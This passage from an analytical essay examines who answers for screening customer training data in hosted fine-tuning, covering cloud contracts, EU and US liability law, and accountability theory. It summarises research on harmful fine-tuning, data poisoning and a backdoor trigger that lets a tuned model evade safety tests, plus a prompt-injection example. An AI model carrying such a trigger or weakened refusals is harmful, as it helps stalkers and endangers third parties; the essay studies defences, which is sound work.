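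| Harmless data weakens the model's refusals | No | No | No | Possibly |

Scanning for harmful content and testing the tuned model don't depend on who wrote the examples or why, so doing both would give a host some protection against poisoning and harmful tuning alike. The usual defences against tampering would mainly protect honest customers from intruders.

### Why the row is missing

This difference explains much of the gap. The four models are largely about security. The Cloud Security Alliance built its matrix on its cloud controls, and the Coalition extended earlier cloud models, so both still treat the customer's data mainly as an asset to protect. For instance, the alliance tells model providers to keep one customer's fine-tuning data out of another customer's logs. This is sensible, but it would not protect the victim of a stalker who uses a fine-tuned model.

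The intended readers probably matter too. The Coalition for Secure AI writes its guidance for organisations that buy or build AI systems, and promises vendors "faster sales cycles" if they document their responsibilities clearly. A buyer wants to know whether the vendor will protect it, and has little reason to ask how the vendor stops other buyers from harming third parties.

But a focus on security can't be the whole explanation, because parts of these models already cover more than intruders. Google's category of unauthorised data includes cases where a company knowingly trains on work it has no licence for, so the wrongdoer is the party training the model. The Coalition assigns responsibility for filtering a chatbot's answers even though it places content safety outside its scope, so it could also have assigned responsibility for the data that teaches the chatbot to give those answers.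 The companies involved may not have thought about hosted fine-tuning in much detail, or they may not have wanted the duty. It isn't clear from their documents which is true.

According to Business Wire, the Cloud Security Alliance is extending the matrix beyond ordinary security to cover loss of human oversight and other large-scale, irreversible harms. The work is planned in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027. It may eventually produce controls on what customers can teach a model, although a focus on catastrophes could again leave out more common harms.

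### What the frameworks do settle

The frameworks assign many of the responsibilities around the training file more clearly. If a company tunes an open-weight model on rented machines, Microsoft makes the company responsible for its own model and data, and the Coalition for Secure AI gives it "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior", which is broad enough to include screening the data. Responsibility is unclear mainly in managed services, where the customer chooses the data and someone else runs the training.

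The Coalition also works through an attack on a finished chatbot. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads, to extract personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's known weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider has to isolate customers from each other, the application developer should have limited what the chatbot could reach, and the company that deployed the chatbot should have classified its data properly. After such an incident, each party would know which part to investigate.

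The Cloud Security Alliance has a system for publishing evidence. Bregkou describes a 320-item questionnaire that companies can use to assess themselves. They can submit the result to the alliance's registry, where a higher level requires a third-party audit. If the alliance added a control on screening customers' training data, hosts would have a standard place to report their screening, and auditors would have a specific requirement to check.

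The Coalition could add a row for screening without redesigning its framework, since its rules allow minor versions to add components. But copying the assignments from its fine-tuning row would often make the developer accountable for screening a file it can't see.

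## Who answers in law and contract for a fine-tuned model

Documentation describes duties, but someone who neglects them is usually liable only under a contract or a statute. Nscale's responsibility matrix, for example, links to a separate page of "contractual terms". Contracts bind the companies that agree to them, and everyone else has to rely on statutes or the general law of negligence and defective products.

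Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in the EU, fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock and misses the morphine chat. Someone asks the chatbot about pain relief, takes the dose it suggests and ends up in hospital. OpenAI trained the base model, AWS ran the tuning job and hosts the result, and the pharmacy supplied the data. Which of them has to compensate the patient?

### What the customer agrees to

In its Customer Agreement, last updated in June, AWS (2026) tells customers "You are responsible for Your Content". Customers promise that their content and their use of AWS will not break the law or AWS's policies. They are also responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. If a former employee broke into the pharmacy's account and added answers about stalking to the training file, the pharmacy would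 be responsible to AWS for the result.

In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) also states that its AI services are not intended to make clinical decisions on their own, and that the customer is responsible for any liability from such use. AWS would probably argue that this covers a chatbot that suggests morphine doses. The terms cited here date from May, and some wording may have changed since, as ConductAtlas' change log, *AWS Service Terms*, lists revisions up to September 11.

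The Service Terms also require customers to comply with AWS's "current technical documentation", which makes at least some of the documentation binding on them. AWS makes no equivalent promise to customers, because it provides its services "as is". Together AI, which hosts and tunes open-weight models, does warrant that its services will "perform materially as described in the standard usage documentation". If Together AI documented a scan of training files and then didn't run it, a customer could claim a breach, but the only remedy would be for Together AI to make reasonable efforts to fix the problem.

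The pharmacy couldn't use Together AI for this job because customers may not send it "financial or medical information of any nature", which rules out 50,000 conversations about prescriptions. This rule would keep the morphine chat out of the training data, but only because the chat is medical.

Both AWS and Together AI may suspend a customer's access immediately. AWS may do so if the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party" or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. Together AI may do so if it sees a "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or a third party. These rights are broader than Nebius' right to delete a model immediately, where the only harm mentioned is to its own service. But neither AWS nor Together AI promises to suspend a customer, so someone who reported the chatbot before the patient was hurt couldn't have insisted on it.

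AWS also has some power to investigate. It may ask customers for information about their content to check compliance, and this could include a training file that Bedrock no longer holds. It may access a tuned model only as needed to maintain or provide Bedrock, or to obey the law. AWS could argue that safety testing a tuned model counts as providing Bedrock, because it describes automated abuse detection as "part of providing the Service".

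### Who pays when an outsider sues

AWS's customers promise to cover its losses from legal claims that outsiders bring over the customers' use of its services. This promise is called an indemnity. If the patient sued AWS, the pharmacy would normally have to defend AWS and pay any damages. The pharmacy would also have to pay AWS an hourly rate for the time AWS staff spent answering subpoenas.

The agreement limits what AWS and the customer owe each other to the fees the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, but this cap doesn't apply to the indemnity. If the pharmacy had spent $5,000 on Bedrock in those 12 months, AWS would owe it at most $5,000 for a botched tuning job, while the pharmacy could owe AWS far more over the patient's claim.

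AWS gives customers in the EU better terms. They don't have to indemnify AWS for losses it caused through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the cap doesn't limit liability for either. The pharmacy might be able to use these exceptions if AWS knew that a safety check had stopped working and left it broken for months. It would have a harder time if AWS had never screened the data.

Hosts give indemnities too, but mostly for intellectual property. AWS defends customers against claims that the output of certain services, including Nova Forge models, infringes someone's rights. Customers lose this protection if the infringement would not have happened "but for" their fine-tuning. Microsoft also defends customers against some claims of this kind, but Azure OpenAI customers qualify only if they have put in place the safeguards listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required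 Mitigations*. A host could similarly defend customers against claims of physical harm if they had screened their data and tested the tuned model. That would give customers a financial reason to do both.

The table compares the main terms at AWS and Together AI.

| Term | AWS | Together AI | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for content | "You are responsible for Your Content" | Customer is "responsible for all of Your Content and Output" | The host |
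| Suspension | For security risks or possible liability, among other reasons | For a "credible risk of harm or liability", among other reasons | The host, if it chooses to |
| Customer's indemnity | Outsiders' claims about the customer's use, with no cap | None in the indemnification clause | AWS, its affiliates and its licensors |
| Host's indemnity | Intellectual property claims, with an exception for fine-tuning | Intellectual property claims, up to $1 million | The customer |
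| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' payments, with exceptions including gross negligence | Whichever party faces a claim from the other |

The last column doesn't list the patient. AWS states that its agreement gives outsiders no rights except under the indemnity section. That section protects AWS's "licensors", a term that might include some model developers, but not people harmed by the customer's chatbot. The patient therefore can't enforce the pharmacy's promise to follow AWS's policies.

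Other companies' terms also shift responsibility towards the customer. Microsoft makes Azure customers responsible for ensuring that the people who use their products obey Microsoft's terms and the law. Nscale's *Acceptable Use Policy* likewise makes customers responsible for their users. Anthropic tells customers that it is "not responsible" for the cloud platforms that offer its models. These clauses divide responsibility between the companies and their customers, but they don't stop the patient from suing any of them under the general law, and the caps wouldn't limit what the patient could recover.

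### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the new version, but the Act doesn't say how large the modification must be. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. An indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original did.

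A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.
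- The one-third threshold: 2.4 × 10^23 operations.
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations.

If the pharmacy's 50,000 chats averaged 200 tokens each, it would have about 10 million tokens. Training on them once would use 1/500,000 of the threshold amount of computing. To reach the threshold in one pass, the pharmacy would need 5 trillion tokens, or 25 billion chats of that length.

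Customers often can't do this calculation for a closed model because they don't know how much computing was used to train it. If they can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times what the pharmacy's job would use on the 8-billion-parameter model.

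The amount of computing used to tune a model is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous, since a few harmful examples can undo its refusals. But the Commission wanted a test that companies could easily apply, and most of a provider's duties concern documentation and copyright. Classifying the pharmacy as a provider would not by itself require it to look for the morphine chat. The Commission also concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

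A much smaller job might arguably count, because the one-third figure is only indicative. Someone who removed the refusals from one of the most capable models could significantly change its systemic risk with very little computing. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, says the guidelines require a case-by-case judgment of what counts as significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says, more strictly, that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third figure. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive answer.

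The threshold appears to be unchanged since 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as deadlines, supervisory powers and legal clarity. The Commission can revise the threshold without a new law, and has said it may do so as technology changes.

### What stays with the developer, and what the host owes

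Below the threshold, the original developer keeps its duties for the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, goes further and reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is also responsible for compliance after someone else makes a small modification. On that reading, OpenAI would be responsible under the AI Act for the pharmacy's version of gpt-oss-20b, even though it has never seen that version. Orrick notes a possible exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name.

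*General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, explains what this means for a company like the pharmacy. A company that puts its own brand on a product built on a lightly tuned model is the provider of an AI system (the finished product) and takes on no extra duties for the model. Orrick's exception therefore probably matters more to companies that sell tuned models than to those that sell chatbots.

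A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification and the data used for it. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk, which could well involve checking the training data. The European Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That suggests original providers should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications, as OpenAI tried to do when it tested deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

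The host could also count as the modifier. In a footnote, the Commission says that who modified a model depends on the circumstances, and that control of the weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". AWS keeps the weights of models tuned on Bedrock, while Nebius lets customers download theirs, so AWS would find it harder than Nebius to argue that the customer is the modifier. This matters little for now because almost no fine-tuning job comes near the threshold.

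Running a small tuning job therefore doesn't by itself give the host duties under these rules. A host that also developed the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, has a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider, though running a tuning job involves much more than storing a file.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, but a fine wouldn't compensate the patient.

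### Modified high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one already on the market or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The amount of computing used doesn't matter. If the pharmacy adapted its chatbot to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it changed only the instructions.

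A provider that trains a high-risk system on data must, among other things, examine that data for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This requirement is closer to a legal duty to screen than anything in the rules for general-purpose models. But it concerns bias, and an ordinary pharmacy chatbot might not count as high-risk.

A company that supplies services for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act's introductory text mentions retraining and testing models as examples of such services, so the duty probably covers companies that host fine-tuning. The pharmacy could use the rule to ask AWS for help checking its data, but AWS wouldn't have to do the checking.

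None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 25. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products.

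### Product liability in the EU

The patient would have a better chance under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which is due to apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume defectiveness or causation in some cases. A contract can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves on who bears the cost.

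A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

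This test is based on danger, so a small training file could be enough to meet it. A company can't rely on the Commission's one-third rule here, because the guidelines expressly don't apply to liability law.

Whether a modification falls outside the manufacturer's control depends partly on whether the manufacturer authorised it. OpenAI sells tuning of GPT-4.1 and runs the job itself, so it would have trouble arguing that it had lost control. OpenAI gave everyone permission in advance to modify gpt-oss, and a court would have to decide whether such general permission counts as authorisation. OpenAI also warned that tuning could remove the model's refusals. On a literal reading, that makes it harder for OpenAI to call the change unforeseen and leave the pharmacy with the whole liability.

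The pharmacy could be liable in any case as the manufacturer of the chatbot, and OpenAI could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. When several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The pharmacy would have a defence as a modifier if the defect was in a part of the product that its tuning didn't affect, but it would need to show that the base model already gave the same dangerous answer.

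The directive could also apply to AWS. It treats some digital services as components if the product can't perform one of its functions without them, and the chatbot can't answer anyone unless AWS runs the model. The patient would still have to show that AWS's service was defective. Whether failing to screen data makes a tuning service defective is an open question.

All the companies might argue that the patient's injury came from bad information and not from a defective product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old directive, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. The revised directive still doesn't treat information as a product. A chatbot is software, though, and the patient could argue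 that its missing safeguard was the defect. I expect courts to take that argument seriously, but they haven't settled it.

### The United States

The US has no general federal statute on who is liable for a fine-tuned model, so liability depends mainly on state law. In the nearest case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The pharmacy's patient would similarly have to separate the chatbot's missing safeguard from its advice about morphine.

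The judge also let claims continue against Google, which the mother accused of supplying a component of the product and helping Character.AI cause harm. The ruling offers only mild encouragement to someone who wants to sue a host, because the mother alleged that the technology came from Google, a role well beyond renting out computers. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

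Fine-tuning also gives developers a traditional defence. In many states, a manufacturer can avoid liability if someone substantially changed the product after sale, but often not if the change was foreseeable. A company that advertises fine-tuning would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, though it could still say that it didn't foresee a particular harmful dataset.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A customer who fine-tunes a model has plainly modified it, and the cloud provider that ran the job might have too. Either can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

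A negligence claim against a host would be difficult because US law usually doesn't require a company to protect strangers from its customers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the group's supporters. The case concerned a federal terrorism statute, but the Court was wary of holding companies liable for offering the public a service that some customers misuse. A host would make the same argument about fine-tuning.

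The host's legal position could be worse if it had promised to screen. In many states, a company that takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, for example if someone relied on it and was hurt as a result. If AWS announced that it checked every training file and the pharmacy therefore skipped its own check, the patient would have a stronger claim against AWS than if AWS had said nothing. This gives hosts a legal reason to write that they "may" screen data, even if they always do.

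## Whether anyone is publicly accountable for screening

A mobile phone company wants a chatbot that answers like its support staff, so it uploads 1,000 old support dialogues to fine-tune a model. In 960 of them, staff help with bills, broken screens and roaming charges. In the other 40, a caller wants to read someone else's messages or secretly track their phone, and the employee explains how. A model that learns from those 40 will be more willing to help stalkers, and perhaps to comply with other harmful requests.

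It is hard to say how much more willing a model becomes to answer harmful requests after training on 40 bad dialogues in 1,000. The closest experiments used files of 1,000 examples, 50 of them harmful. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3 8B on school maths problems and then tested it on harmful requests it hadn't seen before. It answered 15.1% of them unsafely after training on a clean file and 21.0% after training on the file with harmful examples. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 34.9% of answers were unsafe from a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, tuned to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The two teams used different models, tasks and classifiers, so their figures aren't comparable, but 40 bad dialogues are probably enough to matter.

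### The file on three hosts

Public accountability needs a named party, a stated duty, evidence that outsiders can see, and a consequence for failing.

Nscale names the phone company as responsible for "Training data content & quality". It is unclear whether this covers the 40 dialogues, since they are accurate and well written and probably satisfied the callers. Nscale's matrix doesn't mention anyone checking the data, or a penalty for a customer who never opened the file.

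If the phone company tunes gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock, AWS makes it responsible for its content in terms broad enough to include the 40 dialogues, so a named party has some duty. But the only check on training data that AWS describes was for compliance with Anthropic's terms, and it applied to a Claude model that customers can no longer tune. If a stalker's victim sues AWS, the phone company has to cover AWS's losses. This obligation depends on a lawsuit, so a customer that skips screening pays nothing if no one sues.

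Azure comes closest to passing the test. Microsoft has told customers that it scans the file before training and tests the model afterwards, and that a file with harmful content above a set severity will fail. But the four categories Microsoft listed are violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and explaining how to track a phone doesn't obviously fall under any of them. This file could therefore pass both checks even if Microsoft did everything it said it would. Microsoft's documentation also doesn't suggest that it would face a penalty for switching the scan off.

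| | Nscale | Bedrock (gpt-oss-20b) | Azure (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The customer, if "content" includes harmfulness | The customer, in general terms | The customer, as advice; Microsoft describes its own checks |
| Who says it checks? | Nobody | Nobody, for this model | Microsoft, before and after training |
| What could an outsider verify? | Nothing published | Nothing published | The description of the checks, but no results |
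| Who bears a consequence? | Nobody, for failing to check | The customer, if someone sues AWS | The customer, whose job fails; not Microsoft |

Outsiders can learn a little more by becoming customers. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on a harmless dataset of database queries. The original model refused every harmful request in their test, while the tuned one complied with 12.4% of them. The team could still use the tuned model, so OpenAI's checks apparently hadn't blocked it. A researcher could likewise upload the phone company's file to Azure and see what happened. The result would be evidence about only one file on one day, and a host could ban the researcher's account for trying.

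### An accident and an attack

The 40 dialogues could have got into the file by accident or on purpose, and the file could be identical either way. Perhaps callers said the phones were theirs or their children's, staff believed them, and nobody at the company thought about what a chatbot would learn. Or the customer may have written the dialogues to get a model that helps stalkers, and hidden them among 960 ordinary ones.

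Making the customer responsible for screening makes sense in the case of the accident. At a minute per dialogue, one employee could read the whole file in about 17 hours. Someone would have to tell the employee what to look for, because an ordinary quality check might rate these 40 answers among the best in the file. If Nscale or AWS gave that instruction plainly, many honest customers would probably follow it.

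Making the customer responsible for screening doesn't stop a malicious customer, who already knows what is in the training file and would tick any box confirming that the data is safe. OpenAI can't intervene either, because it doesn't receive the file from Azure or Bedrock, which leaves only the host. If the host's documents assign the whole duty to the customer, nobody has a duty to stop a malicious customer, even if the host does so in practice.

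Nguyen and colleagues assume that a user may add harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally" and that the provider is the defender in both cases, with full control over the training. This is simpler than separating the two cases, and a scan of the file has to treat them alike anyway because it can't detect the customer's motives. But the motive matters after the scan, because a list of the flagged lines is safe to give only to an honest customer.

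### How a duty disappears among many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computer systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable because so many people contribute to them. She called this the problem of many hands. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) applies the idea to companies. One builds a model, another runs it and a third puts it in a product, and the result depends on all of them.

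Each company can see only a step or two along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The company that builds a model doesn't know what its customers will use it for, and the customers don't know how it was built, so neither has all the information needed to judge a risk properly. In the worked file, the phone company knows who its callers were but not how easily tuning weakens GPT-4.1's refusals. Microsoft can measure the refusals but doesn't know why an employee explained phone tracking.

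The danger can also come from combining data with a model. The 40 dialogues are harmless in an archive, and the base model refuses to help stalkers, so the danger arises only when the model is trained on the dialogues. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes such risks, which arise when several companies' contributions interact, and calls the result "accountability fragmentation". For commercial reasons, companies may also withhold what they know about risks.

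Faults in AI supply chains are difficult to trace. A carmaker with a faulty brake can usually find the supplier and the batch, then recall the affected cars. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues write in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the conventional practices for finding, isolating and correcting faults. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers also have little documentation of which organisations depend on which.

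The people doing the work may not see screening as their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI, most of them engineers. Many recognised that their systems could do harm but thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One, who built translation demos from existing parts, placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deploys the service. Another compared the work to making machines that make pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. A third had no time allocated for dealing with potential harms.

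One interviewee did look at the training data. A potential client had asked her team to track the actions of garment workers, and the training videos showed them working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team let the project slide until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who inspected the data. Their study shows how easily a sensible division of labour can leave data uninspected, but the interviewees weren't chosen because they ran tuning services, so it can't show what staff at AWS or Microsoft think.

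Contracts can make the gap permanent. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Cobbe and colleagues see a modern version of the last barrier in cloud services, where providers can change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens through it. AWS's terms fit this description quite well, since AWS keeps the tuned model on its own machines and can suspend the customer, while the customer pays if a third party sues.

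Together, these points make a serious case that there is a gap in accountability. Based on the documents, the phone company, the host and OpenAI could each reasonably leave screening the file to someone else, and the victim would have nobody to ask why the file was accepted.

### Four ways to be responsible

The argument from many hands can also prove too much, because it could excuse everyone. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, make it easier to see what is missing by separating four senses of "responsible":

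- **Causal responsibility** means being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues suggest a test under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The file, the training run and the base model would all qualify.
- **Role responsibility** means having a task or duty that comes with a position. On all three hosts, no document gives anyone the specific task of looking for dialogues like the 40.
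- **Legal liability** means being subject to a legal sanction. Several of the companies could be liable to a victim, depending on the country and the facts.
- **Moral responsibility** covers both being the author of an outcome and being open to blame for it. The malicious customer is plainly to blame. In the accidental case, blame depends on who should have looked.

Harm from a fine-tuned model can have many causes and many possible defendants, but no one has been assigned the role of answering publicly for screening. This gap is easier to fix than a long supply chain, because a company can assign the role in writing.

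The chain is also short here. Cobbe and colleagues mainly discuss products that combine services from many companies, where the connections may change with each use. They accept that it may sometimes be right to hold a single organisation to account. In hosted fine-tuning, the whole file sits on one company's machines before training, and that company's software has to read every line. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The host runs the training, controls the process and can stop it, lacking only knowledge of what the data is for. On these criteria, it should have a large share of the duty, and nearly all of it when the customer is malicious.

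The host can't avoid this responsibility just by choosing not to look at the data. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has treated companies as responsible, under data protection law, for personal data that they influenced but never had access to. That law doesn't govern harmful training data, but it is a useful precedent for saying that influence can create a duty even without access.

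### What defence researchers assume

Researchers who design defences against harmful fine-tuning generally assume that the host is responsible for safety. Liu and colleagues write that hosting a tuned model "places complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider". Yi and colleagues put the "onus" on the provider, and Zhang and colleagues write of "direct responsibility". These papers would therefore hold Nscale responsible for the same 1,000 dialogues that its own matrix assigns to the customer.

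The papers give two reasons for holding the provider responsible. It runs the model and delivers its answers, and it may face legal liability or trouble with regulators if those answers are harmful. The first is a good reason to expect something of the provider, but it no longer applies if the customer downloads the weights from a company like Nebius and runs them elsewhere. It also doesn't justify "complete" responsibility, since the customer chose the data and decides who can use the chatbot.

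The legal ground has little support. Zhang and colleagues cite nothing for it. Yi and colleagues cite only *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues cite that paper, Yi and colleagues, and a survey of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a finished model misbehave. One of Liu's three sources therefore relies on another for the same claim. Reuel and colleagues catalogue unsolved technical problems and avoid taking a position on which governance proposals are desirable. A statute, contract or court case would be better evidence of who is liable for a tuned model, and those point to several parties.

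It would be unfair to make too much of this, because these are engineering papers. The customer doesn't control the training code, so a defence that works during training needs a willing provider to run it, and the papers had to assume one. They describe who could use their methods and probably weren't meant to settle a question of law.

They also don't assume that the provider will screen the file. Liu and colleagues treat the harmful and harmless examples as "inseparable", so the host can't simply pick out the 40 dialogues. Their method changes training so the model learns less from harmful examples. With 50 harmful examples in 1,000, it cut unsafe answers from 21.0% to 8.8% and added about three minutes to an 11-minute job. Yi and colleagues cut unsafe answers from 34.9% to 3.3%, but in their efficiency comparison the full method used nearly four times as much memory and time as ordinary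 tuning. A lighter version used about twice as much.

These results support placing a duty on hosts more strongly than the citations do. It usually makes sense to give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm cheaply, and the experiments suggest that hosts often can. But the experiments used small files and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the cost may be different for the largest commercial models.

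### Objections to a duty on hosts

Hosts have several good replies, some of them better than others.

The customer knows the data best. The phone company, for example, should read its own file because it knows which callers had proved that they owned the phone. But a customer knows much less about which examples weaken a model's refusals, and knowing the data doesn't prevent harm if the customer intends it. The customer's knowledge is a reason to give it a duty to screen alongside the host, but not to make it solely responsible.

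Hosts already screen without promising to, as Azure's scan and the tests AWS ran for Anthropic show, so fewer harmful files probably get through than the documents would lead one to expect. A working filter protects potential victims better than a broken one, whether or not the host has announced it. The practical problem therefore seems smaller, but the accountability problem remains because a host can quietly drop a filter it never announced.

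The phone company's customers would not want strangers reading their support chats. A host can meet most of this concern by having software scan the file and keep only the result. Confidentiality is harder to protect in doubtful cases, where a person might need to read a few dialogues to tell a worried parent from a stalker. The host could ask its customer for permission first and let the customer withdraw the file if it refuses. This is slower, but tuning jobs are rarely urgent.

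The most serious practical objection to screening is that filters reject legitimate data. Suppose a scan catches 90% of harmful dialogues and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. These rates are invented, but they would be good for a filter. A clean file of 1,000 dialogues would produce about ten false flags. The chance of getting none is 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000, so a host that rejected any file with a flag would reject almost every file of this size, even clean ones.

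The host could instead reject files with more than 20 flags. It would almost certainly reject the phone company's file, which would get about 46 flags, 36 from the 40 harmful dialogues and ten from the rest. An attacker's file with only ten harmful dialogues would get about 19 flags and would usually pass. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten harmful examples compromised an OpenAI model for less than $0.20, although mixing in 990 harmless examples might weaken the effect.

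Screening errors also cluster in certain files. Nearly every line in Ayala's file for a violence classifier might look violent, so screening would reject the file at any threshold. A host with a duty to screen therefore needs to offer an appeal process. Otherwise, the duty would most burden people who are building safety tools.

Tests of the finished model may catch what screening misses, and for some problems they are clearly better. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on a harmless set of conversation summaries, in which no scan could have found anything to remove, and the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 1.5% to 30.9%.

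A determined customer can get around a test, though. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model to misbehave when a request contained a secret trigger. It complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without the trigger and 92.7% with it. A host that didn't know the trigger would have badly underestimated the danger, while a scan of the file might have detected the harmful examples. The phone company's model could pass simply because nobody thought to ask it about tracking phones.

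The team also tried to repair the models after the harmful tuning by training them a little more on a single example of a refusal. Llama 3 8B then complied with none of the harmful test requests, with or without the trigger, and kept its performance on the customer's task. A host could do this on every job without reading the file. The other models mostly returned to about where they had started, which for Mistral 7B meant still complying with roughly one request in five or six. The repair may also leave a narrow habit that the test doesn't cover, like explaining how to track a partner's phone. Even so, I would give hosts credit for testing and repair, and treat screening as one part of a duty to keep tuned models safe.

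Under US law, hosts can reasonably worry that promising to screen may make them liable, but this concern applies to voluntary promises. If every host had the same duty to screen, none would be at a disadvantage for acknowledging it. A law could also protect hosts that made a proper effort, and banking already has roughly this combination of shared duty and legal protection.

### How banks got a screening duty

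Governments require banks to screen for crime because the money has to pass through them. A bank that handles drug money usually isn't the criminal, just as a host that fine-tunes a stalker's model isn't the stalker. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and related rules, banks must check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. They may not tell the customer about a report, and the law protects them if the customer sues over it.

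This passes most of the four-part test. The bank is the named party, the law states its duty, and government examiners inspect how well it is doing, though the public sees much less because the reports are secret. A bank can also be punished for failing to check. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Criminals had laundered money through it, but prosecutors also objected to the monitoring itself, which did not cover 92% of the bank's transaction volume over about six years.

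Cobbe and colleagues mention similar "know your customer" checks as an option for AI services, which typically do little to verify customers' identities or intentions. These checks might discourage a stalker from opening an account. But Cobbe and colleagues warn that they reveal only a step or two of the chain, and a real phone company would pass them easily.

US banks file millions of reports a year, and many seem to do so to protect themselves. Some have closed the accounts of charities and small money-transfer firms because checking them properly was too much trouble. If hosts faced large fines for every harmful file they missed, they would probably treat Ayala, hospices and police analysts the same way.

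Harmful training data is harder to define than money laundering, which is a crime with its own body of law. Much of the data that would make a chatbot dangerous is legal to write and keep. But a host has more time for review than a bank does, because someone tuning a model could usually wait a day, while a customer paying for lunch can't wait.

### What each remedy would change

There are four obvious remedies, and they do quite different things.

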